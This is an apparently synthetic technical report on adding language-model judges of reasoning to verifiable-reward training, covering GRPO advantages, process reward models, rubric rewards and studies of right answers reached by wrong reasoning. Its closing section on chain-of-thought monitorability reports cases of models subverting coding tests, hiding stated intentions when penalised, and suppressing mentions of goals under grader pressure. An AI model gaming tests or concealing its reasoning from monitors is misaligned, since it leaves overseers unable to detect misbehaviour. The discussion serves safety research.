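# Adding an AI judge of reasoning to correctness rewards in language model training

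## What a correctness check rewards and what a judge can add

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes the right attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, because a reference answer or a set of tests can show whether an attempt is correct.

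The reward depends only on the final answer. A model that reaches the right number through a wrong calculation gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly, and a muddled explanation doesn't lower the reward. One remedy is to have a second language model, the judge, read each attempt and score its reasoning. The judge can catch faults that the correctness check cannot detect, but it also makes mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit them.

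In this report, the policy is the language model being trained, and a rollout is one complete response sampled from it. The verifier is the program that checks the final answer, and the outcome reward is the reward for passing that check. A process reward is any reward, from any source, for the quality of the reasoning.

### How RLVR works

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, the policy received 32 questions and produced 16 rollouts for each. Mathematical answers had to appear in a fixed format, for instance inside a box, so that a rule could find them and compare them with the reference. For programming problems, the verifier ran test cases. A second rule rewarded putting the reasoning between designated tags, but the reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the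 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm that turned these marks into changes in the model was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. It gives every rollout an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces the rollout (if positive) or discourages it (if negative):

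A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so a wrong line in a solution that passes is reinforced as strongly as the correct lines around it.

For example, suppose a tank fills at 12 litres a minute for 15 minutes, then leaks 3 litres a minute for 20 minutes. The policy is asked how much water is left and produces four solutions.

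- Solution A computes 180 − 60 = 120, which is correct.
- Solution B computes 170 − 50 = 120. Both products are wrong, and the two errors cancel.
- Solution C explains each step clearly but ends with 180 − 60 = 110.
- Solution D adds instead of subtracting, gets 240 and explains nothing.

The verifier returns 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation (dividing by the number of rollouts) are both 0.5, so A and B get an advantage of +1, and C and D get −1. Training then reinforces B's arithmetic as strongly as A's and discourages C as strongly as D, although C is one subtraction away from a perfect solution. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, uses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the formula gives the same advantages.

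### When every answer gets the same mark

Now suppose all four solutions end in 120. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and r minus the mean is zero for each solution. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group.) The policy therefore learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all four solutions are wrong, because every reward again equals the mean.

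Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived how a group's update depends on the number of correct rollouts. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update points from the average incorrect rollout towards the average correct one, and its size scales with √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation of the group's correctness rewards. With eight rollouts, this is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none or all are.

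Unanimous groups are common. A policy that solves a problem with probability p produces a unanimous group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 43% for p = 0.9 and G = 8. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so provide no training signal. In the DAPO runs, the share of problems that the policy solved on every attempt kept growing during training. DAPO discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step to an already improved version of GRPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

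Discarding such groups makes sense when the verifier is the only source of reward. But a group in which every answer is right may still mix sound and unsound solutions. If two of four rollouts reach 120 by A's route and two by B's, the verifier returns 1, 1, 1, 1 and the advantages are zero. A judge that passes the sound pair and fails the other gives them advantages of +1 and −1 respectively, so the model can learn from the problem again.

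Dividing by the standard deviation in the same formula enlarges small differences as well as large ones. If a judge scores four equally good solutions 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, the last one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest about −0.6. Training then strongly favors the last solution because of a difference that may be noise.

### What a judge can score

A judge may score the reasoning chain, the intermediate calculations or the clarity of the explanation. The tank problem shows why these should be kept distinct, though people tend to call them all "good reasoning". The reasoning chain is the plan and the logic that connects its steps. Here, the plan is to work out how much flowed in and how much leaked, then subtract. Solution B has the right chain but gets two calculations wrong. Solution D correctly calculates 180 + 60 = 240, but its chain is wrong because it adds the leak.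 Solution C has the right chain and two correct products, but gets the subtraction wrong.

Clarity is different because it depends on what a reader can follow. C is clear but wrong, which makes it the difficult case for a judge, since a fluent explanation can lead the judge to accept the last line along with everything before it. A correct solution can also be unreadable. DeepSeek found that its model, trained on rule-based rewards alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. To address the mixing, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. A program can do little more than count words here, so it takes a person or a language model to judge whether an explanation skips a step that its reader needed.

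Suppose, then, that a judge gives each tank solution a single pass or fail for its reasoning, and that it misses C's slip.

| Solution | Final answer | Verifier | Advantage from verifier | Judge | Advantage from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct throughout | 120 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| B: two errors that cancel | 120 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: clear, wrong subtraction | 110 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
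| D: adds, no explanation | 240 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The judge corrects the verifier's mistake about B. But used alone, it would train the policy to produce more solutions like C, which are wrong and persuasive. This is the basic reason to add a judge to the correctness check rather than replace the check, whatever formula combines the two scores.

### From step labels to rubrics

The idea of rewarding the process is older than RLVR. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, run at DeepMind with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The choice of feedback made little difference to final answers. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got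 22.3% wrong. The choice made more difference to the reasoning, since human raters found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of the correctly answered solutions from the best model trained using only final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

These rates are rough, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if an error counts only when both raters mark it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough. The same two rules give 0.5% and 7.1% for the process-based method.

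Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict only whether a solution would end in the right answer. To their surprise, its scores agreed better with human labels of the steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. Training a policy against that reward model reduced the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%. A learned scorer may therefore pick up something about sound reasoning even when nobody labels the steps, although the researchers warned that the effect could be specific to the dataset.

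A process reward model (PRM) is a reward model that learns from labelled steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built the best-known one at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers marked steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. After each step, the trained PRM estimates the probability that the step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If a PRM gave 0.95 to each of the three steps in solution A, A would score 0.86. If it gave 0.05 and 0.10 to B's two wrong multiplications and 0.95 to its final subtraction, B would score below 0.005.

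When the PRM picked the best of many sampled solutions, the system solved 78.2% of a set of difficult competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% when the PRM chose among 100 samples and 63.8% when a reward model trained on final answers chose. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, so their results leave open whether its scores stay reliable when a policy is trained to raise them. DeepSeekMath reports training a policy with a PRM inside GRPO. On two benchmarks, a model of 1.3 billion parameters did better when trained with step scores than with one score per solution.

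Labels were the main obstacle. Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgements, and researchers have since looked for alternatives. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, has a model check each step several times independently and combines the verdicts into synthetic labels.

Meanwhile, the practice of RLVR moved away from learned scores. The Tulu 3 team tried adding a reward model's scores to the correctness reward on GSM8K and got noisier results than with the correctness reward alone. Their reward model had learned general preferences between chat responses, so this is weak evidence about a judge that checks steps. DeepSeek made a more relevant choice a few weeks later. It used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for process, because it had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the policy raises its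 measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computation. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on a small budget, describes preference tuning as teaching taste using a learned judge and RLVR as teaching judgment using a program. Adding a judge of reasoning to RLVR brings back the learned judge that the program had replaced, so DeepSeek's objection still needs an answer.

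What changed after early 2025 was the form of the learned judge. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a judge with a rubric is a language model that reads a rollout and decides whether it meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each criterion a weight w and a mark c of 1 or 0, and defined the reward as

r = (sum of w × c) / (sum of w)

For the tank problem, the listed criteria might be an inflow of 180, a leak of 60, a subtraction, and a correct final result. With equal weights, a judge that noticed C's slip would give C three out of four, or 0.75. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct final answer, which a program can check. In a second variant, the judge reads the weighted list and returns one overall score instead of adding up scores for each criterion.

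In the version published at a 2026 conference, Gunjal and colleagues reported that rubric rewards gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, over judges that rated each response on a scale. The original experiments trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They also covered fields that usually lack a correctness check, so they showed that rubrics make better rewards than bare ratings but did not test what a rubric adds to a verifier that already works.

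Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took up that second question in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They wrote rubrics for individual mathematics problems to catch solutions whose answer passes the verifier although the reasoning contains an error or a gap. Solution B would fall under what they call numerical coincidence. Their example is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with the rubric reward reduced "miracle steps", jumps to a correct result without a derivation, by 71%. Commercial services now offer both kinds of reward. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a product that lets customers choose between custom code and a "Model as judge".

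A PRM learns what counts as a good step from labels, so a developer who wants to change that standard has to collect new labels and train again. A judge with a rubric is usually a general-purpose model following written instructions, and the developer can change its standard by editing those instructions. The instructions can also be specific to one problem, which Mang and colleagues consider an advantage because PRMs can be too generic to detect subtle fallacies. The names don't always follow this distinction. *PAPO* (2026), for example, uses "rubric-based PRM" for what most people would call a judge with a rubric.

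Neither a process reward model (PRM) nor an AI judge is a verifier in the strict sense. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs make the scoring of steps opaque and open to gaming, problems that RLVR had removed from the scoring of answers. The objection also applies to judges, because reading the rubric doesn't show how the model will apply it. The paper proposes checking each step by program instead. This works when a solution consists of software components with declared input and output types, but not when it is written in ordinary English, which has no such types to check.

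## How often correct answers rest on wrong reasoning

A judge adds computation to every training step and makes errors of its own, so a team should first check whether its policy produces unsound correct solutions, meaning right answers that rest on faulty or incomplete reasoning. In recent estimates, these make up roughly 30% to 50% of open models' correct answers on competition-style mathematics. The figures depend heavily on the problems and on how strict the grader is, and some researchers argue that RLVR alone makes unsound solutions less common.

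### Six kinds of unsound correct solution

Before turning to rubric rewards, Mang and colleagues studied how a model gets right answers from wrong reasoning. They sampled four solutions to each of 170 problems, drawn from AIME 2024 and three other mathematics benchmarks, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on final answers alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways faulty solutions had still reached the right answer. Four PhD students then read the solutions, classified the faulty ones and noted anything the list had missed.

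| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts it for every n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
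| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 when the true one is 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Miracle Steps | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |

One solution can show several of these faults. In an example from the paper, a model must find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation for all positive integers n. After two failed guesses, it tries the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks the case n = 1 and declares the pair valid for every n. Then it computes f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. The categories also overlap. Solution B to the tank problem, with its two cancelling errors, looks like a numerical coincidence, but the instructions that Mang and colleagues gave Gemini list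 cancelling errors under outcome irrelevance.

The students judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of the model's 403 correct answers (38%), slightly more than the 131 cases in the table. The most common fault is a missing check on something like a zero denominator, which many teachers would take off a mark for or let pass, so 38% is not the share of answers that were luck. Numerical coincidence and Miracle Steps, the two kinds of fault in which the derivation gives the answer no support, make up 43 cases, or roughly one correct answer in ten.

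### Answers the model can reach without reasoning

Miracle Steps are the most puzzling of the six kinds of unsound solution, because the written reasoning doesn't explain where the correct value came from. To look for its source, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer, with no reasoning. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each point, to collect 64 candidate answers per problem. The correct answer was among the candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

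Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely contributor. The model may have seen the problem before and may recall the answer without being able to rebuild the derivation. They also considered whether the problems were too easy or the model was guessing blindly. The problems were probably not too easy, since the model solved under 20% of the competition-level ones on a first attempt, even with reasoning. Blind guessing doesn't fit because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model also did about as well on OlympiadBench, where an answer may be a formula or a function.

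The link to memorisation remains a correlation, as the paper acknowledges. There were few Miracle Steps cases, and allowing 64 candidates makes the test lenient. Some problems may also have features that let a model narrow down the answer without solving them, which would raise both the probe's success rate and the number of Miracle Steps. For training, the cause matters less than the effect, because the verifier rewards the shortcut as highly as a derivation. The probe needs no judge, so a team can easily run it on its own training problems to find those the policy can answer without reasoning.

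### Stronger models on problems chosen to provoke the fault

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models from 2025, since a small model might just be bad at mathematics. They picked 32 problems that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model answered each problem once, and people graded the results. Reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini.

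These rates come from a set limited to problems that a model had already answered correctly through wrong reasoning. The same models would probably have lower rates on ordinary problems. The samples are also so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 31% for GPT-5 and from about 30% to 67% for o4-mini. Mang and colleagues add that o4-mini tended to skip steps, which made its solutions hard to check and may have inflated its rate.

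The individual failures are more informative than the rates. On a problem about four points on a line, every model overlooked some of the possible orders of the points. On another, GPT-5 ignored the case of a zero denominator, while Claude found the right pair of numbers by trial and error and then claimed without proof that no other pair would work. Even a stronger model can therefore reach a correct answer while skipping steps needed to prove it.

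### Wrong steps in right answers, and right steps in wrong ones

A judge can also grade each step separately, which shows how much of a solution is wrong. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark every step right or wrong in 1,000 solutions to problems from the DAPO training set. Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions with its long reasoning mode switched off.

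| Final answer | Steps | Solutions | Steps in total | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All right | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | At least one wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong | All right | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

Half of the solutions with correct answers (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of the steps in these solutions were wrong. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right. A verifier's reward reinforces the wrong steps in solutions with correct answers and discourages the right steps in solutions with wrong answers, so it misdirects a large part of each update.

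The reliability of these percentages depends on the judge. It saw the reference answer and was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct. A step that subtracts correctly from a wrong number therefore counts as right, which raises the share of right steps in failed solutions. Xie and colleagues compared their training judge with human graders, but that comparison didn't cover this step-by-step judge. Even a small error rate would matter, because the correct-answer solutions had five steps on average. A judge that wrongly failed 13% of sound steps would find a fault in about half of five-step solutions even if every step were sound. The 18 solutions with a wrong answer and no wrong step suggest that the judge also missed some errors, although a faulty reference answer or a solution cut off early could explain them too.

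From the same step marks, Xie and colleagues compute a Faithful Reasoning Rate, the share of all solutions with a right answer and no wrong step. For the four tank solutions it is 1/4, since only A qualifies. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the untrained Qwen3-8B had a rate of 13.3%, and two versions trained with rubric rewards had rates of 34.5% and 46.7%. The rate rises whenever a model solves more problems, so a higher rate doesn't by itself show that reasoning has become sounder. The untrained model had only four right answers, and the judge found no wrong step in any of them. Despite its name, the rate also doesn't measure whether the model used the reasoning it wrote.

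### The case that RLVR already favours sound reasoning

If training on final answers removed unsound reasoning by itself, a team could save the cost of a judge. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such training does at least push in the right direction. Let p be the probability that the policy reasons correctly on a problem, α the probability that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the probability that incorrect reasoning does. Their main assumption, the Logic Prior, is that α is greater than β. In a large group of rollouts, the average GRPO advantages are then

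sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so each update makes sound reasoning more likely, although the reward never depends on the reasoning directly. The result requires a group that isn't unanimous, and it covers only the training problems, with no guarantee for new ones.

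Suppose p = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. The average reward is then 0.54 and σ is about 0.50, so sound solutions get an average advantage of +0.72 and unsound ones −0.48. Among the unsound solutions, the 70% that end in a wrong answer get −1.08, and the 30% that end in the right one get +0.92. The theorem holds for unsound reasoning as a whole, but particular bad habits can still become more common. If solutions that never check for a zero denominator reach the right answer 80% of the time on this problem, their average advantage is +0.52, and training strengthens the habit. Missing checks like this were the most common fault in the model that Mang and colleagues trained on answers alone. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned errors in pre-training that lead to right answers, and that GRPO may then reinforce them.

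Their evidence comes from an argument about what RLVR achieves. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that, as K grows, an untrained model catches up with its RLVR-trained version on this measure, and concluded that RLVR only makes existing solutions easier to sample. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's late successes are guesses. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if its chain of thought (the text that the model writes before its answer) is also correct. If C of G samples have the right answer, and D of those also have correct reasoning, then

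Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K)/(G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K)/(G choose K)

For the four tank solutions, C is 2 and D is 1. With K = 2, Pass@K is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 and CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 3/6 = 0.50.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that the DAPO team had trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the untrained model caught up on Pass@K but stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. Mang and colleagues call the same measure Verified Pass@N. Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on answer correctness, reached 26.7% on AIME 2024 at N = 1,024, 31.2 points below its ordinary Pass@N. Even after RLVR, a model may have no sound solution among its attempts at many of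 the problems it appears to solve.

Wen and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on a judge's verdicts. They trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of RLVR, and the copies trained on later solutions did better on AIME. This held even for solutions in which the judge had found errors, which suggests that the remaining errors become less serious as training goes on.

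The improvement is incomplete, however. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and graded the reasoning during training. In an earlier preprint under the same title, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that on hard training questions the share of right answers rose faster than the share of those right answers that had sound reasoning. After 400 steps the policy answered most of the fully learned questions correctly almost every time, yet on the median question the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. By then almost all groups for these questions are unanimous, so the verifier can't reduce the other 30%. Wen and colleagues concede that rewarding answers alone may be unable to remove these faults. Their results therefore support RLVR as a first stage and leave room for adding a judge once most groups are unanimous.

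### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A chain of thought can be free of errors and still have little to do with how the model got its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure this with two scores.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) shows how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The experimenter cuts the chain of thought after k tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability p_k that it gives to its eventual answer. With all T tokens in place, this probability is p_T. Then

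CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are equal. Suppose a model gives the answer 120 a probability of 0.95 before it has written anything about the tank, and stays there. Its CIR is zero, and the reasoning is decoration. If the probability is 0.05 for the first three-quarters of the text and 0.95 after that, CIR is about 0.54 (with logarithms to base 2).

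Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a chain of thought is complete enough for someone else to follow. The experimenter deletes the final answer and gives the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A chain of thought that includes the calculation 12 × 15 − 3 × 20 would probably score 1. If it contained only a plan to work out the inflow and the leak, it would probably score 0, because the second model would have no numbers to use without the question.

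Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, even though RLVR generally improved accuracy. On small sudoku puzzles, the trained model only restated the rules before answering. In one run with a Llama model, the chain of thought for a number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's template. On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason first was 18 points more accurate.

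These findings conflict with those of Wen and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. Yu and colleagues also ran their experiment on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where RLVR raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. On the puzzle tasks, the two scores rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. The theory predicts something similar. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer equally often, so α equals β and both average advantages are zero. RLVR seems to improve reasoning only on problems that the model can't solve without reasoning. The evidence is limited, since one study used a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and the other mostly a 3-billion-parameter model on short tasks.

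Neither CIR nor SR measures soundness. Solution B to the tank problem would score well on SR, because a reader who follows its wrong products arrives at 120. Yu and colleagues give a real example from their MATH run, where the problem asks for the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square of area 4.5, but the trained model describes a triangle with different corners that also has area 4.5. Its reasoning is still wrong, though longer and more detailed than before training.

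Low CIR and SR scores call for a remedy other than a judge of correctness. On eight tasks where both scores were near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, then applied RLVR. CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, SR ended at about 0.65 instead of under 0.1, and accuracy was also higher. A team whose policy hardly reasons can try this before building a judge.

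### Measuring the share for a particular policy

Nearly all these estimates come from mathematics and from models that differ in size and training, so a team can't assume one applies to its own model. Measuring the rate directly takes a few days of grading. Programming may differ from mathematics. Wen and colleagues regard ordinary Pass@K as reliable for code, because tests run the program and a guess rarely passes, though Mang and colleagues point out that a program can pass with hard-coded outputs.

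1. Draw problems at random from the training set and sample solutions from the policy with the settings that training will use. Keep one solution per problem that passes the verifier. Several solutions to the same problem tend to share a fault, so they carry less information than their number suggests.
2. Write down what counts as unsound before anyone grades. Record serious faults, such as a Miracle Step, separately from an omitted check that changes nothing.
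3. Have two people grade each solution independently, without seeing a judge's verdict, and report the share under both rules: either grader finds a fault, or both do. The two rules can give very different rates, as they did in the DeepMind study of grade-school problems.
4. Have the candidate judge grade the same solutions and a larger random sample from the same source.
5. Compute the share and its margin of error. If u of n correct solutions are unsound, the share is s = u/n and the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). A share of 20% has a margin of 8 points with 100 solutions and 4 points with 400. If the graders find no fault in n solutions, the true share is probably below 3/n.

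In the data from Mang and colleagues, 152 of 403 solutions (38%) were unsound. Treating the solutions as independent gives a margin of error of 5 points, but they came from only 121 problems. If solutions to the same problem always shared the same verdict, the effective sample would be 121 and the margin 9 points, so the true margin is between 5 and 9 points.

Gemini, acting as the judge, marked 185 of the same 403 solutions (46%) as unsound, 8 percentage points more than the human graders did. A team can subtract this difference from the judge's result on a larger sample. If Gemini marked 45% of another 2,000 solutions as unsound, the corrected estimate would be 37%, with a margin of about 4 points, including the uncertainty of the correction but ignoring the clustering of solutions by problem. That margin is only slightly narrower than the margin from the 403 human grades alone, because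 the judge and the graders disagree on 12% of solutions. A more accurate judge would narrow it further.

There is no published threshold for how many correct answers must rest on unsound reasoning to justify adding a judge. A team that needs only correct answers can tolerate more unsound reasoning than one whose users will read and rely on the solutions. The trend is easier to act on than the level, so it helps to repeat the measurement after a short run of ordinary RLVR. If the share of correct answers with serious reasoning faults is still falling, the verifier reward is still helping and the team can wait to add a judge. If the share has levelled off and every answer in most groups is now correct, further training on the verifier alone is unlikely to reduce it.

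## Choosing whether the judge reads the hidden reasoning or only the written solution

Reasoning models usually produce a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, in which they work out an answer, and then a written solution. A team should decide which text the judge will read before writing any criteria, because a standard that suits a finished solution can be wrong for rough work. The choice also matters for safety, because developers read chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, and a reward that depends on this text can teach a model to write whatever the grader scores highly. The evidence favours grading only the written solution, although rewarding the solution can still influence the chain of thought to some extent.

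### One text or two

In most academic experiments on judges, such as the one by Xie and colleagues, the written solution is the reasoning, so the judge has only one text to read. When the two are separate, the verdict can depend on which one the judge reads, as three attempts at the tank problem show.

| Chain of thought | Written solution | Verdict on the written solution | Verdict on the chain of thought |
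|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the leak, notices the mistake, then subtracts | 180 − 60 = 120 | Pass | Depends on how the judge treats the abandoned step |
| Recalls that the answer is 120 and looks for numbers that fit | 180 − 60 = 120 | Pass | Fail |
| Computes 180 − 60 = 120 | 170 − 50 = 120 | Fail | Pass |

In the second attempt, a judge that reads only the written solution can't tell that the model started from the answer. A judge that reads the chain of thought can, but the policy can satisfy it by leaving out the sentence about recalling the answer. The reasoning is then no sounder, and anyone who reads the chain of thought has less evidence of how the model reached its answer.

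Such clues are valuable in a deployed model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This report uses the word more narrowly, to mean how well an overseer, typically another language model, can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), the company treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and has relied partly on chains of thought for monitorability.

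Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseeing models by reading their chain of thought is imperfect and may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for AISI before release and reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

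### What happened when rewards reached the chain of thought

The best-known warning against grading chains of thought comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). A language model that read a reasoning model's chain of thought could detect when the reasoning model exploited loopholes, for example by subverting the tests in a coding task. When OpenAI penalised the reasoning model for writing down bad intentions, the model hid them and most of the misbehaviour continued. OpenAI has since had a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

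Such a policy has proved difficult to follow. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error affected office tasks, tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. An earlier error had exposed chains of thought in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes.

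In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety research organisation Redwood Research treats the incident mainly as a failure of process, and notes that Anthropic's safety claims did not depend much on monitorability at the time. It's unclear how much the exposure changed the models. One reader objected that a grader checking whether a task is complete doesn't need the chain of thought, so seeing it shouldn't change the score. Others replied that graders often also apply broader standards of conduct, and those graders would mark a model down for writing that it planned to cheat.

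*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) describes a similar fault in OpenAI's own training. A new automated system detected that graders had access to the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

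OpenAI checked for damage by comparing graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't, and found that both gave much the same rewards. A score from OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, again without an effect on the score, but did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it rewarded particular properties of the chain of thought, such as sounding more confident. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than were affected in the training of any released model, and they still didn't change the properties substantially. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

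Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. Its author judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected chains of thought, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. Since 1.5% of rollouts were affected, this would happen in 15 rollouts per million. The policy could gradually learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its monitorability score. The author put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

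The review adds that OpenAI may train at such a large scale that even this tiny fraction exceeds the training in most research on the subject. This point is weakened by an arithmetic error, as the review gives the fraction as 150 in a million, which is ten times too high. Its criticism of the grader comparison doesn't depend on that number. OpenAI compared the effect of seeing the chain of thought with that of slightly rewording the grader's prompt. If rewording changes 3% of verdicts, the comparison can't detect whether seeing the chain of thought changes 1%.

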